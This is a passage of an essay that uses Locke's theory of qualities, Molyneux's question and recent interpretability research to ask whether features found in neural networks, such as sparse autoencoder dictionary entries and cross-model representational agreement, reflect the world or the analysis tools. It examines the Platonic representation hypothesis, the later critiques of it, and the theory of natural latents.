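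Leask and colleagues illustrate how a dictionary's size can affect which features it finds, with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A blue square activates two entries in a six-entry dictionary that has one for each colour and one for each shape, but only one in a nine-entry dictionary that has one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer entries are active, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the network's activity, not as the list of features the network uses.

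Defenders of features as units can reply that these results count against particular dictionaries, not against the existence of units. The autoencoder recovered independent features in artificial data, and about half the dictionary entries for GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

A more basic objection is that a network may have knowledge that no single internal state represents. A chess program might always move its knights correctly through the combined effect of many small calculations, without any state that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Adding entries to the dictionary would not capture it, because there is no single state for an entry to describe.

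In the example of colours and shapes, we cannot tell from the activity alone whether there are six units or nine, but we might be able to tell from its effects on the rest of the network. If changing blue to red has the same effect on later layers whatever the shape, the network treats colour as a unit. If blue squares have effects that blue and square do not have separately, the network needs a unit for the combination. Testing this requires intervening on the activity.

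### What interventions can establish

An intervention on a dictionary entry must not disturb everything else, and replacing the activity with a reconstruction does disturb it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an edit that avoids this. If a researcher changes the strengths from *a*ᵢ to *a*′ᵢ, the new activity is

*x*′ = *x* + Σ(*a*′ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ,

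so whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in place. The edit may still push the activity to values that never occur naturally. The survey therefore warns that a successful edit supports a claim about the edit, and that explaining the unedited network takes more evidence.

Researchers can also check the edit by comparing it with other changes of the same size. In tests on first letters, *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses random directions and entries for unrelated letters as comparisons. If a change in a random direction made the model favour S as often as the S entry did, the effect could not be attributed to the entry itself.

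Causal tests can overturn conclusions based on when an entry is active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single entries and looked at the cases in which this had any effect. A linear probe predicted the sign of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35 percent of these cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the entry, were right in 91 to 97 percent. Even an entry whose direction exactly matches a known feature may fail a causal test, because the encoder may never switch it on when the feature is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026).

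An intervention can also succeed when the dictionary's directions are poor. Korznikov and colleagues edited a model's facts about cities by replacing the strengths of some dictionary entries for Paris with their strengths for Tokyo. The goal was for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Fully trained dictionaries scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The researchers had trained a procedure to choose which entries to replace, and with so many entries available, a good choice can make up for poor directions.

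Researchers often test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by translating its states into the algorithm's variables, swapping the values of those variables and checking the output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation may take any form. In one experiment, randomised language models passed such a test every time on a task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence, because the translation performed the computation that the models could not. This is Newman's objection applied to interventions instead of relations. Requiring the translation to be linear avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues note that this assumes networks store information linearly, and some features are curved.

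An intervention that has no effect isn't conclusive either. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, so switching off a feature that the network uses may change nothing.

Interventions can therefore separate tool artefacts from learned structure, but only if the researcher chooses the feature and the translation before the test, predicts a specific change in the output, and compares the result with the effects of equally large random changes and with results from a randomised network.

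These checks should come before any of Locke's, because it is worth asking whether a feature tracks the world only once there is evidence that it comes from the network rather than the analysis tool. The "Christian" entry from the randomised network would pass some of the tests for tracking the world, since it changes when the subject of a text changes from Christian leaders to carpentry and stays the same in a different typeface. A researcher who began with those tests might decide that the network had a feature for religion, when it had learned nothing. For Haiku's character count, there is evidence that the feature comes from the network, because replacing the count changes where the model breaks the line.

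## Whether agreement between models shows that a feature is about the world

A feature that comes from one network's random starting weights, or from one run of an analysis tool, should not turn up in a separately trained network. Agreement between networks might therefore be a sign that a feature is about the world, especially when one network learned from pictures and the other from text. Similarly, Locke notes in Book II, chapter 5 of the *Essay* that we get the ideas of space, shape, rest and motion through both sight and touch, but the idea of colour only through sight. This might suggest that two senses can agree about a quality only if it is really in the object.

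Locke did not use detection by more than one sense as his test for primary qualities. Solidity is on his list and would fail that test, because he thought that we get the idea of it from touch alone. He wrote that anyone who wants to know what solidity is should put a flint or a football between their hands and try to bring their hands together. He also denied that two senses must match from the start when they detect the same quality.

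### Molyneux's question

In July 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux wrote to Locke to ask whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Locke did not reply, but Molyneux sent a simpler version in 1693, and Locke included it in the next edition of the *Essay*. Both men answered no, because the man knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned how a corner that presses unevenly on his hand will look. Locke thought that looking at a globe at first gives people only the idea of a flat circle with varied shading, and that they learn by habit to judge it round.

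According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, many scholars think that answering yes to Molyneux's question would have fitted Locke's wider views better, since he held that sight and touch both give us the idea of shape. J. L. Mackie suggested that Locke meant only two-dimensional shape. Berkeley also answered no, but he went further than Locke because he thought the ideas of sight and touch were not alike at all. Leibniz answered yes, as long as the man had time to get used to seeing.

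In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five people who had been blind from birth until cataract surgery. The patients could match shapes by sight alone and by touch alone, but they did barely better than guessing at recognising by sight a shape they had only felt. Three of them succeeded a few days later. Critics reply that the patients' new sight may have been too poor for a fair test.

Chicks avoid this problem because a short time in darkness does not harm their sight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in the dark and left each one for a day with wooden cubes that were either smooth or studded with bolts. They then showed the chicks both kinds in the light, behind a mesh. Chicks that had felt smooth cubes spent 61 percent of their time near either cube by the smooth one,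 compared with 45 percent for chicks that had felt bumpy cubes. Chicks therefore seem to hatch with some link between touch and sight. But every object was a cube, so the experiment tested whether chicks could tell smooth from bumpy, rather than a globe from a cube.

Locke's reason matters more for networks than his answer does. Two systems can both track an object's shape without either being able to match its own states to the other's. Someone has to establish the match by presenting the same objects to both. According to *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, Molyneux's question is standardly read as being about whether sight and touch share a spatial structure. We can ask the same about an image network and a language model once we know which caption goes with which picture.

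### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares the pictures and text that networks learn from to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there see of real things.

The idea that separately trained networks learn the same features is often called universality. In a test called stitching, researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple learned map. If the combined network still works, the two networks have compatible representations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed in 2015 that stitching can work between a network trained on pictures of objects and one trained on pictures of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later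 ones. Other researchers have found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in many vision networks.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item *i*, let *A*(*i*) be the *k* items closest to it in one network and *B*(*i*) the *k* closest in the other. The score is the average over all items of

(number of items in both *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*)) / *k*.

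Suppose *k* is 3 and the item is a picture of an apple with its caption. The image network puts the picture closest to pictures of a tomato, a pear and a red ball. The language model puts the caption closest to captions for a pear, a tomato and an apple pie. The two sets share two of their three neighbours, so this item scores 0.67. Rotating either network's activity would not change the score.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models on a set of Wikipedia pictures and captions. But the scores reached only 0.16, where 1 would mean that both models gave every item the same nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

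"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways. A network trained on many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than one trained on a few. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for two networks to differ.

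They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which each event *z* produces exactly one picture *x* and one caption *y*, and no two events share either. Two pictures then occur near each other exactly as often as their captions do, so

log [*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) / (*P*(*x*₁)*P*(*x*₂))] = log [*P*(*y*₁, *y*₂) / (*P*(*y*₁)*P*(*y*₂))].

Some networks learn to distinguish pairs that occur together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such network's similarities equal these values, up to a constant, whether it learns from pictures or captions.

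The argument fails when one caption fits different scenes, as "an apple" fits both a red apple and a green one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and words carry different information. No picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours. They suggest that in such cases the amount of shared information limits how far models can agree.

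### How much the models agree

Later work has disputed both the size and the meaning of the agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can score higher without their representations being more alike. First, some measures compare all the similarities between items at once, and these give even unrelated representations a positive score when a model has thousands of dimensions and the test has only 1,024 items. That score rises with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

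To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a threshold *τ* that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score *s* to

max((*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0).

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With centred kernel alignment, a common global measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

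Agreement about neighbours is weaker than either form of structural match defined earlier. A map could put every town next to the right towns and still misplace whole continents.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. With only 1,024 items, two networks may share a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, still comparing ten neighbours, agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In the larger collection, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with a photograph of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car.

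Agreement of 0.008 is still far above chance, which would give only 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1 percent of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that pictures and text share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

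In a test with ImageNet photographs, longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement was 51 to 58 percent of that between vision networks, on a measure that ranks all the distances between items. Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by their scores on reasoning tests and found that these models did not continue the original upward trend in agreement.

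*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies conflict partly because their measures require different amounts of agreement. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so at least some of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing finer detail. Koepke and colleagues say something similar, and the two papers disagree more about how to describe the result than about the result itself.

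The correction by Gröger and colleagues holds up less well. Shi and colleagues show that it can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore still an open question.

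*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. Part of its evidence comes from the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour comparison. They also prove, for a simple idealised model, that two learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of distances but disagree on their sizes. If real networks behave this way, the order of distances comes from the data, while their sizes come partly from the training objective. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

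### Natural latents

A more theoretical argument for convergence starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis. The alignment researcher John Wentworth summarises it as the claim that most human concepts capture whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. Suppose that a system observes two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and explains them by a hidden variable, or latent. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

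- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated regions have states *X*₁ = (*t*, *a*) and *X*₂ = (*t*, *b*), where *t* is the temperature and *a* and *b* are unrelated details of how the molecules move. We can work out *t* from either region, and once we know *t*, knowing more about one region doesn't help us predict the other.

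Suppose a second system explains the same observations with another latent *M* that also satisfies mediation. If *M* left the temperature *t* uncertain, the two regions would still be correlated after we knew *M*, because both contain *t*. That would contradict mediation, so *M* must determine *t*, though the second system may also keep track of *a* or *b*.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The second system could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent, so a concept that is certain to be recoverable from any such system must be redundant, meaning recoverable from each part alone.

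The theorem assumes that both systems make the same predictions and divide the observations into the same parts. Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth acknowledged in the discussion of *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong that the result can break down when predictions agree only approximately. He added that anyone who applies it directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". A claimed proof that would have extended the theory was also withdrawn after its authors found a fatal flaw.

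The theorem would not identify individual features in any case. Diameter and redness together determine the mixtures *u* and *v* from the earlier example, and vice versa, so one system could use diameter and redness while another uses *u* and *v*.

The natural latents theorem also does not separate primary from secondary qualities. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which we can work out from any small patch of a photograph of it. If the patches had nothing else in common, colour would be a natural latent, and every system that made the same predictions about the photograph would have to represent it. But the photograph came from a camera designed for human eyes. A system with infrared sensors would observe something else, and the theorem does not establish whether its latents would match.

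### Agreeing about the channel

Agreement between networks can have many causes besides the world they represent. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and vision networks learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take. Many of these networks use similar architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that resemble people, and that available hardware favours certain designs.

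Networks with the same kind of input can therefore agree on a channel artefact, as many vision networks did with camera traces. They can also agree on something observer-relative. In the study of the night sky, most of the language models had learned the same sphere of stars. Everyone who wrote their training text lived on Earth, so we could not tell from the models' agreement that the sphere depends on where the observer is.

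Comparing pictures with text rules out some of these explanations, since text has no lens. But people wrote the captions, and they mentioned what they noticed and had words for. The broad categories that Koepke and colleagues found in both kinds of model, such as cars and birds, are also the ones that people find easiest to name. Cars and birds do differ, so the categories may also be in the world. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from the way people describe it.

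*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises another difficulty, known to philosophers as the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature is active for apples and also for red balls seen from far away. It might represent apples, in which case its response to the balls is an error, or it might represent "apple or distant red ball", in which case there is no error. A second network with the same feature would have the same correlations, so agreement between the networks could not show which of these the feature represents. The paper suggests looking instead at how a system uses a representation in its tasks, which causal interventions test.

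### One world at several scales

Physics gives another reason to doubt that all capable systems will arrive at one representation. Temperature is a property of a gas as a whole and not of a single molecule. The equations for flowing water treat it as continuous, while a chemist treats it as separate molecules. Someone designing a pipe could not easily use the variables that someone designing a drug needs, or vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell's example also depends on a choice of scale, since the regions of gas must be large and the gas must have reached equilibrium. A system that followed a few molecules for a trillionth of a second would have little use for temperature.

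Locke expected the same description to apply at every scale, from a grain of wheat to its smallest particles. Physics has not confirmed this, since electrons have no known size or shape.

This is a good argument against the idea that all networks converge on the same features, but a much weaker argument that features depend on the observer. Once someone asks about the temperature of a bath, everyone with a working thermometer gets the same answer. The choice of scale affects which features a network needs, but a feature at any scale can match relations that don't depend on the observer.

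### Whether wider data would help

Defenders of convergence can reply that the shared quirks are temporary. Today's networks learn mostly from web text and photographs. If future networks also learn from satellite images, medical scans, sound recordings and protein structures, then by the argument from many tasks, features that depend on one source should become less useful, while those that help with all of them should remain.

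It works for quirks that differ between sources. Suppose that a feature's error has one part shared by every source, with variance *c*², and another that is independent in each source, with variance *s*². Averaging over *m* sources gives an error variance of

*c*² + *s*²/*m*.

If *c*² is 1 and *s*² is 9, the total is 10 with one source, 1.9 with ten and 1.09 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1 with any number of sources. A lens's colour fringes contribute to *s*², while anything that comes from people choosing what to record, and at what scale, contributes to *c*².

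Critics can also overstate this point. Instruments do not all have the same bias just because people build them. An infrared camera records differences that its designers cannot see, and X-rays reveal how the atoms in a protein are arranged, which nobody has ever seen. Researchers have to check case by case whether two sources share a particular bias.

This dispute stems from a disagreement between structural realists, who would treat convergence as discovery, and those who see it as a product of similar training. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* covered only five papers, classifying three as structural idealism and none as structural realism. One person did all the classifying and chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow without specialist knowledge. The five did not include *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which compares its hypothesis to the realist view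 that science converges on truth.

### Which agreement counts

Agreement is good evidence that a feature is about an object only if the networks would probably have disagreed otherwise. We can express this as the ratio

*P*(agreement, if the feature tracks the object) / *P*(agreement, if it is an artefact).

Suppose two networks learned from the same camera's pictures. They might agree on a feature 90 percent of the time whether it is a real shape or an artefact, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and their agreement is no evidence either way. If one network learned from photographs and the other from touch, they might agree only 60 percent of the time about a real shape but 5 percent of the time about an artefact, which gives a ratio of 12. Weaker agreement between very different channels can therefore be better evidence than near-perfect agreement between similar ones.

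| What differs between the two networks | What agreement makes less likely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | An accident of one training run | The data, the sensor or the architecture |
| The cameras and the websites | Traces of one lens or one site | Sensors that imitate human eyes |
| Pictures for one, text for the other | Traces of lenses or tokenisers | What people notice and describe |
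| Pictures for one, touch for the other, with no captions | Human colour vision and vocabulary | The choice of objects and scale |

Researchers could base the comparison in the last row on Molyneux's question. They could train one network on photographs of several thousand objects and another on pressure readings from a robot's hand as it handled the same objects. They would use some of the objects to learn which states of the two networks correspond, as the newly sighted man would have to match sight with touch, and test the match on the rest. If both networks placed a new cube closer to a brick than to a ball, and by about the same proportion, neither the camera's quirks nor human vocabulary would easily explain the agreement.

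A feature for colour would have no counterpart in the network trained on touch. That alone would not show that the feature is observer-relative, since a feature for solidity might have no counterpart in the network trained on photographs.
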